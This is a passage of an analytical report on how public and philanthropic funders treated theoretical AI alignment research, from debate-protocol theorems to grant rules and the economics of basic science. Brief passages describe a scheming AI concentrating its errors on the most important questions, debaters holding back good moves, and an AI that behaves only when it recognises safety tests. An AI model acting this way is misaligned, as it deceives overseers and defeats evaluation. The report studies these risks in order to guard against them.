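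In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, Bob gives each one a probability, and Alice picks a probability to dispute. The theorems about this protocol concern what happens once neither player can do better by changing strategy. Roughly, they aim to show that

share of answers that are correct ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small error rate.

The questionable assumption is stability, the condition that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 20 independent subclaims are all true. If Bob is certain of each subclaim, he should be certain of the conclusion, but if he is 95% sure of each, he should think the conclusion only 36% likely. The outcome of the debate would then depend on small differences in probability that nobody can settle.

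If the conclusion follows from the majority of 15 independent pieces of evidence, each 80% likely to point the right way, the majority will be right 99.6% of the time. Lowering each piece's reliability to 75% only reduces this to 98.3%, so this argument is stable.

The second argument works only if the evidence is independent. An AI could cite 15 studies that all rely on the same faulty data, in which case the conclusion is 80% likely at best. UK AISI therefore asked how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, both in mathematical models of debate and in real fields such as engineering. Human judges don't solve the problem, because they share many long-lasting biases.

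UK AISI also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, the debaters may first have to interpret a vague question, and if they interpret it wrongly, the rest of the argument is useless. The present theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows how such steps should go, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

One possible improvement comes from the theory of error correction. A computer can protect a piece of data by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

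3e² − 2e³

UK AISI asked for a theorem about arguments in natural language, similar to the threshold theorems for computation. Those theorems show that repeating an error-reducing step can make an unreliable computation as reliable as one likes, provided that its parts fail less often than some limit. For example, if three copies of a part each fail independently 10% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote among three such votes is wrong about 0.2% of the time. A similar theorem for arguments would need a definition of a separate copy, since three versions of the same argument may all contain the same mistake.

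A theorem could also create stability that is useless. Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, noted that mathematicians can rewrite some problems so that they always have plenty of independent evidence. The protocol therefore also requires that Alice knows how to answer the subclaims correctly. Alice and Bob must also be the same model or similar ones, because a much stronger Alice may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. This means a developer can't simply have a weak but trusted model play Bob against a powerful one.

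A developer who relies on the present theorem must show that the questions being debated have stable arguments, which is difficult. If the developer wants answers to 1,000 research questions and only 300 have such arguments, the theorem doesn't guarantee that debate can produce correct answers to the other 700. A threshold theorem for arguments might extend the guarantee to many of them, so that the safety case would cover much more of the system's work.

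Another way to strengthen the safety case is to prove a weaker guarantee for questions that nobody can answer with certainty. UK AISI says the current theorems provide no guarantee for these questions, and it would like a theorem showing that the debate at least produces the model's honest best guess. Its first attempt at a definition is roughly that an answer is honest if no quick test, using the debaters' knowledge, can tell mistaken answers from correct ones much better than chance. An honest system could still be wrong, but only in ways it had no practical means of noticing.

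Either theorem would support just one of the four claims in the debate safety case. UK AISI asked for help with the others too:

| What the developer has to show | What UK AISI asked theorists for |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play | A protocol in which holding back good moves doesn't pay, and ways to tell when training has got stuck |
| Debaters who play this well are rarely wrong | Weaker stability conditions, and protection against judges' systematic mistakes |
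| The error rate stays low after deployment | Methods that keep it low when the questions change |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Limits on what a system can do when it errs |

The last row may matter as much as the theorem. With an error rate of 0.1%, a system will get about ten of 10,000 questions wrong. Ten random mistakes might do little harm, but a scheming system could save its mistakes for the ten most important questions.

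Some of the requests were much narrower. How much more computing power Bob needs than Alice depends on several factors, including how many levels of subclaims the argument has and how small ε must be. UK AISI asked for a way to remove just one of those factors, or a proof that it was unavoidable. It also noted that the proof that a good Bob exists depends on an algorithm that takes exponential time, so the work can double with each small increase in the size of the problem. It suspected that the exponential time was necessary and asked for a proof or a counterexample.

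### Moonshots and agent foundations

The "moonshots" entry on the same list is only a few lines long and has no subproblems. In it, UK AISI asked whether there were other ways to build and deploy advanced AI that would credibly reduce the risk of misalignment, and how hard they would be to achieve. One of its three suggested readings was a paper by Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism.

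A complexity theorist who proposed to remove one of Bob's factors could cite UK AISI's own explanation of why the problem mattered. Someone proposing a moonshot had to write their own explanation, in a problem statement of no more than 500 words.

Kosoy's ideas had a larger place elsewhere. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* has a section on inner alignment and agent foundations, recommends the logical induction paper as background, and turns several of Kosoy's ideas into specific questions. One is about traps, meaning mistakes that a learner can't undo. Learning theorists often measure performance by regret:

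regret after T steps = best total reward available − total reward the learner earned

A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But a learner might face two doors, one leading to £1 at every step forever and the other to an empty room it can't leave. If it picks the wrong door, it misses out on £1 at every step and can never use what it has learned. When the learner knows nothing about the doors in advance, no strategy can guarantee low regret, so a solution needs some other source of information or a weaker goal.

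UK AISI asked for an algorithm that could cope with traps even when the real world is not among the possibilities the learner has considered. AISI suggested testing the algorithm on password-guessing games.

It also asked for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware used for leading AI models, rather than about idealised reasoners. UK AISI thus made practical computing limits part of the question, which avoided an objection that an Open Philanthropy advisor had raised to MIRI's work in 2016.

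UK AISI argued that, without agent foundations, developers would depend on makeshift fixes that could stop working once a system changed its own decision rules. MIRI had made much the same argument, but UK AISI presented the research as a branch of learning theory, which many more people are qualified to review. That was a sensible way to reduce the difficulty Open Philanthropy had faced in finding judges, though it would help only the parts of agent foundations that learning theorists consider part of their field.

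### How would a ten-year programme have scored?

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria. The last column below is an estimate of how a theorist with a ten-year programme would have done on each.

| Criterion | What UK AISI wanted | Likely result for a ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that advances the research priorities | Good, if the theorist can link it to a question on the list |
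| Feasibility | A realistic plan for reaching the goals within the timeline and budget | Poor for the programme as a whole |
| Innovation | More than a small improvement on existing work | Very good |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route by which people will use them | Poor, unless early results are useful by themselves |
| Team and resources | Relevant expertise, a track record and a justified budget | Good for an established theorist, harder for a newcomer |

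UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they had to pass all five criteria. A proposal that scored 5 out of 5 on four criteria and 1 on feasibility would fail despite averaging 4.2. At the Long-Term Future Fund or in the S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator might have been enough to get it funded.

UK AISI also said that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term effects. But it recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months if it was paying for them directly. These rules suited research that could be finished quickly even if its effects came late, such as a proof that takes a theorist a year but that nobody needs for another ten.

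The payment terms also favoured predictable work. The fund normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers reported on their milestones, so a university had to cover salaries first and claim the money back. In exceptional cases the funders would consider one payment in advance. If a team could not finish, the funders might end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless there were valid reasons.

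Theorists can't promise to prove a theorem by a set date, but they could still work with the Alignment Project's terms, because UK AISI accepted research papers as deliverables and had specifically asked for proofs that some things are impossible. An applicant could choose milestones such as a survey of known results, a proof of a simple special case, and a written account of why an approach failed. It is less clear whether the funders would have accepted several months in a row without a deliverable.

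The ten-year theorist would have done best to apply for the first two years as a separate project. Continuing for all ten years would then have required four more grants. Even if each had an 80% chance of approval, the chance of getting all four would be only 41%. These terms protect public money reasonably well, but they offer nothing like the tenure Hubinger had proposed.

UK AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who spent about four weeks helping to improve the proposal but had no vote on it. This made the process easier for people new to alignment, since a mathematician who knew little about AI, for example, could get help explaining why a result would matter.

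### What the fund chose

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of applicants. The 60 projects are in eight countries and include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The announcement doesn't give the number of theoretical projects or the amount each project received. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects joined with up to $165,000 a year each from CIFAR's programme.

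One clearly theoretical award went to Ben Van Roy at Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* says that his project will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Van Roy is also working with Ramesh Johari on a second project, led by John Duchi, about what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences. The first project fits the conceptual payoff defence well, because other researchers could use a good model of misalignment even if it led to no guarantee.

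The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead another theoretical project. They study mechanism design and information design, which concern how rules and information affect what people choose to do. One of their subjects is what an AI system should remember.

Memory could affect whether an AI behaves safely. Suppose 10% of an AI's tasks are secret safety tests, and it loses 20 points for misbehaving in a test but gains 1 point for misbehaving in a real task. If it can't tell them apart, misbehaving loses it an average of 1.1 points per task (2 lost from tests, less 0.9 gained from real tasks), so it does better to behave. If it remembers enough old tests to recognise new ones, it can behave in those and misbehave everywhere else. Making it forget could therefore be a safety measure. This reasoning depends on the AI weighing gains and losses as people do in economic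 models, which may not be true of a trained network.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, combine theory with experiments. Training can lead a network to any of several solutions, and it is hard to predict which. The two are working on a training method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If this still holds for large models, developers might be able to calculate which kinds of solution are likely and steer training towards the safer ones. The project will test the method at a larger scale, so any failure of the theory could become visible within the grant period, which suits a fund that pays by milestones.

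UK AISI also highlighted an award to LawZero, a nonprofit building a system called Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and advises the Alignment Project. UK AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest during the assessment, and the advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's direction, so Bengio may have had no part in the decision.

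These five projects show that the fund paid for theory, some of it by people with strong reputations in other fields. They aren't a sound basis for estimating what share of the money went to theory, because UK AISI picked its three examples to illustrate the range of the portfolio and Stanford was reporting on its own staff. The awards also don't reflect UK AISI's preferences alone, because each coalition member could score applications by its own criteria.

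### The second round

Official statements differ on whether the £27 million was the amount awarded or the amount available. In February 2026 the British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, described the money as available for alignment research. *The Alignment Project*, the fund's official notice, later stated that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The average award was up to £450,000 if the later wording is right, and lower if some of the money was meant for a second round. The people who ran the fund have since called it a £30 million project, so some of the difference may be due to loose rounding.

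The press release also announced a second round for that summer, and UK AISI told researchers to expect applications to reopen then. The institute later changed its notice to say it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expected to offer other academic grants but did not name a replacement or explain the change.

Staff departures are one possible reason. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau left UK AISI's alignment work to help found Resolution in June 2026, and more of the team planned to follow. The fund had relied on experts to improve every shortlisted proposal and to keep in touch with the winners, usually through monthly calls, so repeating it without them would have been hard.

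The founders had also changed their approach to organising theory. In 2025 the alignment team described most of its theoretical problems as separate pieces that scattered specialists could solve in parallel. The founders' launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, argues that the important ideas will come from combining fields, and that groups which share ideas only every six months will have few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrives. For example, a complexity theorist may prove that debate is safe once both players have reached their best strategies, but the proof is useless if training never gets them there. Whether it does is a question for learning theory.

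Both views could be right about different parts of the work. An outsider can prove a clearly stated theorem without knowing much about the rest of the safety case, but choosing which theorem to prove is harder to delegate. The founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times the Alignment Project's total of about $36 million. Most of the grant will pay for Resolution's own work, but Resolution plans to spend a small part on alignment research elsewhere, which could help some of the outside theorists who had been waiting for the second round.

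## How do other government calls treat theoretical proposals?

The United States put public money into mathematical work on AI safety before Britain did. The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million programme in 2023, and the defence research agency DARPA followed in 2024. Canada began making grants in 2025. All three have paid for some theory, mostly about systems that someone can build and test.

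### A drone and an ideal agent

Suppose an engineer proves that a drone steered by a particular neural network has at most a one in 10,000 chance of a collision on any flight in winds of up to 40 km/h. Other people can check this. About 30,000 simulated flights without a collision would support the claim with 95% confidence, and weather records would show how often the wind exceeds 40 km/h.

Suppose a theorist proves that agents of a certain kind will seek power in most environments, which is roughly what Alex Turner studied with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Before anyone can test the theorem, they have to decide whether some real system is an agent of that kind, and people may disagree about that for years.

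Both theorems concern safety. The engineer's theorem limits the behaviour of a specified system, while Turner's, like most of agent foundations, is about agents in general.

### The National Science Foundation wanted a proof and a demonstration

NSF ran its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones. NSF expected to make about nine awards in each of two years.

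The call required more than theory. A mathematical proof could be enough to support a claim that a system met a safety specification, since NSF accepted "analysis corroborated empirically and/or with mathematical proof". But NSF also required every team to validate its methods through simulation, prototyping and "integration with actual (including sub-scale) learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with a machine learning component. NSF would return a larger project's proposal without review if it included no experiment on an actual system.

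NSF would also return any proposal that lacked one of four labelled sections. The engineer with the drone could fill them in easily:

1. *Components*: the neural network that steers the drone.
2. *Rationale*: why a limit on collisions matters, in plain language.
3. *Safety plan*: the assumption about wind, and a method for working out the risk.
4. *Validation*: simulated flights, then real ones.

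"Logical Induction" would have fit the first section poorly, since its reasoner is not a component of anything, and the last section even worse, since its algorithm is too slow to be practical. An agent foundations proposal could therefore fail before any expert looked at the mathematics.

The subject matter was less of an obstacle, since NSF's list of dangerous failures included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers call goal misgeneralisation. But NSF was more doubtful about proofs than ARIA's David Dalrymple. It thought that verifying a system for all possible inputs might be impossible, and that many guarantees would have to rest on test data from realistic but pessimistic conditions.

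In the first year, NSF awarded $10.9 million. According to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, the money went to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. Two of the laboratory's professors, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, received one of the smaller awards to connect the design of a system before its release with the way it adapts afterwards. Another award, described in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, is for work on the engineering foundations for assessing the safety of whole systems, such as self-driving cars and industrial robots.

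These awards are weak evidence of which theories Open Philanthropy liked, because NSF made the decisions and Open Philanthropy could only observe the reviews. Its willingness to support a programme with these conditions is better evidence of its views. In 2021 it had asked for projects on deep learning systems, and the NSF programme similarly encouraged university researchers to study existing systems.

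The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

### DARPA hired separate teams to prove and to check

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* programme tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. DARPA explains in its web summary that a model that answers a question correctly may answer differently when someone rewords it. Testers can't try every wording, so DARPA wants a theory of generalisation, meaning how well a model's results on some questions carry over to others.

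One of the tools DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly a model's output can change:

change in output ≤ L × change in input

Suppose a model rates the danger of chemical recipes from 0 to 1 and gives one recipe a 0.2. A mathematician has proved that L, the most the rating can change per unit of distance between recipes, is 3. Every recipe within a distance of 0.1 must then score 0.5 or less, so a single test covers infinitely many cases. But the method depends on how distance is measured, and two wordings of the same question may be far apart in the form the model receives them. L may also be so large that the limit is useless.

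DARPA's call *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) asked mathematicians for "mathematical results related to generalization, empirically validated". The requirement for empirical validation excluded pure theory. The mathematicians also had to write software that demonstrated their results, which other teams would test on open models such as Llama. DARPA would not select any organisation for both jobs, so no organisation would be the only one to evaluate its own results.

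For individual test problems, DARPA requires a method to use some of a model's results to predict the others to within 5%. For example, if the model scores 80 on the questions held back, the prediction must be between 76 and 84.

The work runs in two 18-month phases, each ending in an evaluation. The call gave no total budget. People and organisations outside the United States could apply, subject to security and export rules. Applicants had only three weeks to submit a two-page abstract, and only those DARPA then encouraged could send a full proposal. This process suited theorists who already had a promising method.

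DARPA made an award to the research organisation SRI International in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's contract notice *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the software company received a $3.7 million contract to lead testing and evaluation of other people's theorems.

By 2026 DARPA was also turning down work for having too little theory. DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication* (2026) opened a programme in April on how AI agents communicate. DARPA (2026) told applicants in its answers to their questions that better performance was not enough "without creating and validating a new mathematical theory" of why a method works. Applicants still have to validate the theory, but a theorist who studies agents in general might fit the programme, for example by proving when agents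 with different information can reach agreement. The programme's stated aim is a science of AI, though, and a theory that improves communication between agents could make them more capable without making them safer.

### Canada mostly paid for tools and social research

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and gave CIFAR C$27 million to run an independent research programme. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and loss of privacy, rather than the longer-term risk that AI might threaten humanity's survival. This priority put agent foundations at a disadvantage even before there were any rules about theoretical work.

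CIFAR's first call, in early 2025, covered both fundamental and applied research and typically offered $100,000 for up to a year. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the ten winners. Sheila McIlraith's project is among the closest to theory. It aims to turn documents such as a training manual into formal rules that people can read and an AI agent has to follow.

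Another CIFAR scheme, Solution Networks, pays teams to develop prototypes, practices and tools. Memorial University's *Call for Solution Networks* reproduces the rules, which exclude proposals "whose primary goal is to drive new knowledge or understanding". No other call discussed here rules out pure theory so plainly. CIFAR gave $700,000 each to two networks, one on AI systems that discriminate against dialects and one on fake evidence in court, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that the programme awarded $2.4 million in 2025, so more than half the money went to a scheme that excluded pure theory.

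In October 2025 CIFAR invited proposals led by social scientists and humanities scholars, offering up to $70,000 a year for two years. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) lists philosophy as an eligible subject, so a philosophy professor could have proposed conceptual work on alignment. But societal impact made up 35% of the score, more than any other criterion. A proposal that got 3 out of 10 for impact and 9 on everything else would total 6.9, just below one that got 7 on everything.

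Economists did better. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists eight winners, including a project by Clemens Possnig and colleagues on letting communities steer a model's behaviour. One technique they plan to use is quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on a question takes n² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four. This lets people show how strongly they feel, but each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last. Quadratic voting is real theory, though it concerns the voters more than the AI.

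Canada's most theoretical alignment projects were funded through the UK's Alignment Project for one year, and possibly a second, according to Brooks. Zhijing Jin will use game theory to seek provable guarantees for groups of AI agents that work together. Such results can apply to any agents that respond to incentives as the theory assumes, so this project comes closer than the others to a general theory of agents. Bei Jiang will adapt statistical tools to estimate how often specified models fail when the failures are too rare for ordinary tests to detect.

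The next large sum is for testing. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 includes $50 million for the AI Safety Institute. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced that the institute would expand its ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models".

### Which calls could pay for which theory?

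| Call | Money | Longest project | Who could apply | Theory about a specified system | Theory about agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | US$20 million in total | Four years | US universities and nonprofit research organisations | Yes, with validation | Only if tied to a working system |
| DARPA, 2024 | No total in the call | Three years | Almost anyone, subject to security rules | Yes, with validation | Only if it predicts how real models perform |
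| CIFAR, Solution Networks | C$700,000 per network | Three years | Mixed teams with a member at a national AI institute | Only as part of a tool | No |
| CIFAR, October 2025 | Up to C$140,000 per project | Two years | Canadian faculty, led by a social scientist or humanities scholar | Yes, if it has social importance | Possibly, through philosophy or economics |

The last two columns are a reading of the rules, and a sympathetic reviewer might stretch them.

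Public accountability explains part of the pattern. NSF requires a report on each project's outcomes for the general public, and CIFAR asks for one on findings and impacts after the first year. A theorist may have to report that the problem was harder than it looked. Governments also want safety research to serve their own goals. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and treats public trust as a condition for this. A theorem about ideal agents probably won't help build that trust the way a tool that detects fake evidence might.

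Eligibility rules affect agent foundations more than most fields because so many of its researchers work outside universities, though the rules were not written to keep theorists out. MIRI might have qualified for NSF's programme as a nonprofit research organisation, but John Wentworth could not have applied alone. CIFAR's October call required a faculty post.

Short awards matter most in Canada, where a one-year grant can pay a postdoctoral researcher to work on an existing idea but leaves little time to develop a new one. Award length can't fully explain how these calls treat theoretical proposals, since NSF required validation even though it allowed up to four years, twice the longest period the UK's Alignment Project recommended.

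### Do the rules protect quality or exclude useful work?

A validation rule requires someone to check whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real system. Under NSF's rules, the researchers who proved that debate works for stable arguments would have needed a plan to test the method on a real model. They might then have learned how often arguments are stable.

In its call, DARPA argues that measurement needs better theory, using the example of AI models that seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as they grew. Later work attributed this to the way people scored the tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 35%, which looks like a leap. The example supports equally well the view that theory needs careful measurement, since anyone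 who had built a theory of sudden leaps would have been explaining an effect of the scoring.

However, researchers can validate a theory only on systems they have, and some of the most serious problems may appear only in more capable systems. A small prototype may be unable to deceive its testers, so a theory of when deception benefits an AI system could pass or fail the test for irrelevant reasons. NSF's rules are also poorly suited to negative results. A proof that no oversight method of some kind can work would save other researchers years of work, but its author would have no safety guarantee to demonstrate. UK AISI, by contrast, asked for such proofs.

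How much a validation rule matters depends on what other funders do. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, ten of which would prove useful, and can afford 15 but can't tell which are good. Choosing at random, it would fund one or two useful projects. If a validation rule removed 80 of the useless proposals and five of the useful ones, the funder could pay for all 15 that remained, including five useful ones. That would be clearly better for this funder, but if every funder adopted the rule, the five useful projects it removed would be turned down everywhere. Those applicants would need someone like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, who can support a theorist without asking for a prototype.

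## Does the record of basic science support paying for theory with no clear use?

Governments have sometimes funded research without asking for a prototype. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush (1945) urged the American president to pay for research "performed without thought of practical ends". Bush had directed the government's wartime research office, and his report led to the creation of the National Science Foundation five years later.

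Bush accepted that nobody could predict where a particular investigation would lead, but he thought it "statistically" certain that some basic research would prove highly useful. He also thought industry would not pay for enough basic research because it was essentially noncommercial. By his estimates, industry and government spent about $309 million on research in 1940, nearly all of it applied, while universities and research institutes spent $35.5 million.

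Bush's argument seems to fit theoretical alignment research, but it holds only "statistically", so it depends on having many projects. If a country pays for 1,000 unrelated projects, each with a 1% chance of a great success, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If a fund can afford only 20 such projects, the chance that they all fail is 82%.

### Why companies pay for too little basic research

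In 1959, the economist Richard Nelson gave Bush's point about industry a firmer basis. He argued that basic research mostly makes later inventions possible, and because nobody can predict which ones, a company that pays for the research will often see others benefit.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research. First, research is risky, and companies can't insure against failure, because a team that gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Second, it is hard for a company to keep the benefits of its research. If tests show that a metal resists high heat, other researchers may think of testing related metals, and no practical patent law could make them all pay for the hint. Third, knowledge costs very little to share, so ideally everyone would get it free, but then nobody would earn anything by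 producing it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greater for more basic research, whose results are mainly useful for doing more research.

A theorem about AI safety could easily be worth more than it costs and still attract no private funding. Suppose it would cost £1 million to prove and would save each of ten AI companies £300,000. It would be worth £3 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone. If it would save each company only £30,000, no company would pay for it either, and they would be right not to, because its total value of £300,000 would be less than its cost. A lack of private money therefore doesn't show that a piece of theory is undervalued.

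Arrow also noticed that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it. They may judge it by the average value of similar information in the past, and will then choose badly if the items differ a lot. He thought governments probably had no better method than estimating future returns to research from past ones. Anyone who defends alignment theory by citing the record of basic science is making this kind of estimate.

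His remarks on uncertainty are more helpful to a funder. Early in an investigation, nobody has good grounds for preferring one line of research to another, so it makes sense to start with a wide variety and gradually drop the less promising ones. This is a version of the diversity defence, but the funder must find out which lines are less promising and stop paying for them.

Nelson later objected, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), to explaining university research simply as a response to market failure, because showing that one institution does a job badly is little evidence of how well another does it. Similarly, a funder who knows that AI companies won't pay for a theory still needs evidence that theorists would produce something useful.

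### How often does basic research pay off?

The best-known evidence is anecdotal. In 1611 Kepler conjectured that the way grocers stack oranges packs spheres as densely as possible, and the mathematics of sphere packing later helped engineers send information over noisy channels. Riemann had already developed the geometry Einstein needed to describe curved spacetime. Rowlett, a mathematician who collected seven such cases for the journal *Nature* in 2011, concluded that nobody can force these applications and that they can take centuries.

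*When Math(s) Turns Out To Be Useful*, a Scientific American blog post about Rowlett's collection, pointed out that a few successes can't show whether most mathematics is a waste of time. Rowlett could have found seven good examples whether one theory in ten had proved useful or one in ten thousand. Soares's examples of Shannon on chess and Turing on computation have the same weakness.

To avoid this bias, researchers have to start with all the projects and count the failures as well. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, did so for 365,380 grants, almost all of those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made from 1980 to 2007. They looked for patents that acknowledged a grant directly, and for private-sector patents that cited a paper the grant had paid for:

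| Type of patent | Grants with a direct acknowledgement | Grants with a paper cited in a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Any life-science patent | 8.4% | 31% |
| Patent on an approved drug | Under 1% | 5% |

Most of the measurable benefit therefore came through companies that used other people's published research, as Nelson and Arrow would have expected.

Basic and applied grants did about equally well. Patents cited research from 35% of the grants that concerned a disease and 30% of those that did not, though the second group may have taken longer to contribute to new drugs. This counts against the view that basic research is a luxury, but Li and colleagues also found little support for the claim that it is much more valuable than applied research.

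A citation is an imperfect sign of influence, because applicants cite papers partly to satisfy the law. It also doesn't show that the invention depended on the grant. To address this second problem, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used NIH funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons that had little to do with how promising they were. They found that extra funding led to more private patents.

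Mathematics research is further from patented inventions than medical research is. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research papers. They counted a paper cited by a patent as one step away from it, and a paper cited by that paper as two steps away. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% were connected to a later patent, typically two to four steps away. Mathematics was among the most distant fields.

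This fits the idea that mathematics helps other sciences, which then help inventors. But a chain of citations is weak evidence that the earliest paper mattered. If a patent cites one paper with 30 references, and each of those has 30 of its own, up to 900 papers lie three steps from the patent, and the inventor may have needed none of them.

Much of the "basic" research in this record also had a practical purpose. NIH, for example, funds research on worms as part of its mission to improve health. Nelson wrote in 2006 that by far the largest share of modern science is in fields defined by their practical applications, and that these are mostly the fields industrial research managers find useful. The political scientist Donald Stokes named this kind of work after Pasteur, who sought a deep understanding of microbes in order to solve practical problems.

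Alignment theorists can fairly say that their work belongs in the same category, since they want to make AI safe. But in Nelson's main example, William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had already built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and this led Shockley to a better theory of semiconductors. Theorists who study trained neural networks are in a similar position, because they have a working device nobody fully understands, whereas agent foundations mostly concerns machines nobody has built. The record of basic science therefore supports theory about trained models better than it supports agent foundations.

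### Hits-based giving

A funder can do well even if most projects fail, as long as the rare successes are large enough. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy would support work with more than a 90% chance of failure. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is no better than one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

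Karnofsky's evidence came mainly from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky argued that one such success could make up for many failures. Philanthropists are also well placed to take these risks because they don't have to make a profit or satisfy voters.

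He concluded that Open Philanthropy should give up some rules that are sensible elsewhere. It would not insist on strong evidence or follow the majority of experts, although it would worry if no expert agreed with it. Its staff would have to understand a subject deeply themselves or trust someone who did. Open Philanthropy took this approach in 2017, when one outstanding reviewer persuaded it to give MIRI more money.

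Karnofsky also did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because he feared that staff would otherwise avoid good projects that were hard to explain. The policy is reasonable, but it makes the funder's decisions harder for outsiders to assess, since a grant with a thin public explanation may still have been carefully reasoned.

The arithmetic of such a portfolio is simple. Say a fund gives 20 theorists $500,000 each, for a total of $10 million. Each project has an independent 5% chance of a success worth $20 million and is otherwise worth nothing:

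expected benefit = 20 × 5% × $20 million = $20 million

The expected benefit is twice the cost, even though there is a 36% chance that all 20 projects fail. But if each project's real chance of success is 2%, the expected benefit is only $8 million, and the money would have been better spent elsewhere.

The fund might not discover its mistake. If each of its 20 projects had a 5% chance of success, all 20 would fail 36% of the time. If each had a 2% chance, all 20 would fail 67% of the time. A fund that began by thinking these two cases equally likely should still think, after 20 failures, that there was a 35% chance its projects had the higher odds. Venture capitalists also depend on a few big successes, but they can eventually see which companies made money.

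Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science were more likely to have extremely low or extremely high value. This is some evidence for betting on science-based research and accepting failures, though it doesn't help a funder estimate how many failures to expect.

Karnofsky admitted that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember successes and forget failures. But he argued that he had not chosen them from a huge number of possibilities, since each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of the leading philanthropists interested in their cause. This is a fair point about the donors, but a large foundation makes many grants, so the successful grants could still have been picked from a large pool. Peter Wildeford later raised the same concern in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 for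 a study.

The funder has since become somewhat more cautious. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's update of the essay, warns that the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose safer grants. The funder now asks for clear goals and outputs that others can understand, and it rejects projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. A theorist still working out what the right question is could fail that test.

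The new version also mentions disappointments, such as research on using gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Its main example of scientific success is David Baker's protein design laboratory, which the funder began supporting on a large scale in 2017. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The funding was a bet on an unproven method, but Baker already led the field, and his laboratory could make the proteins it designed and test whether they worked.

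### Is alignment theory a similar bet?

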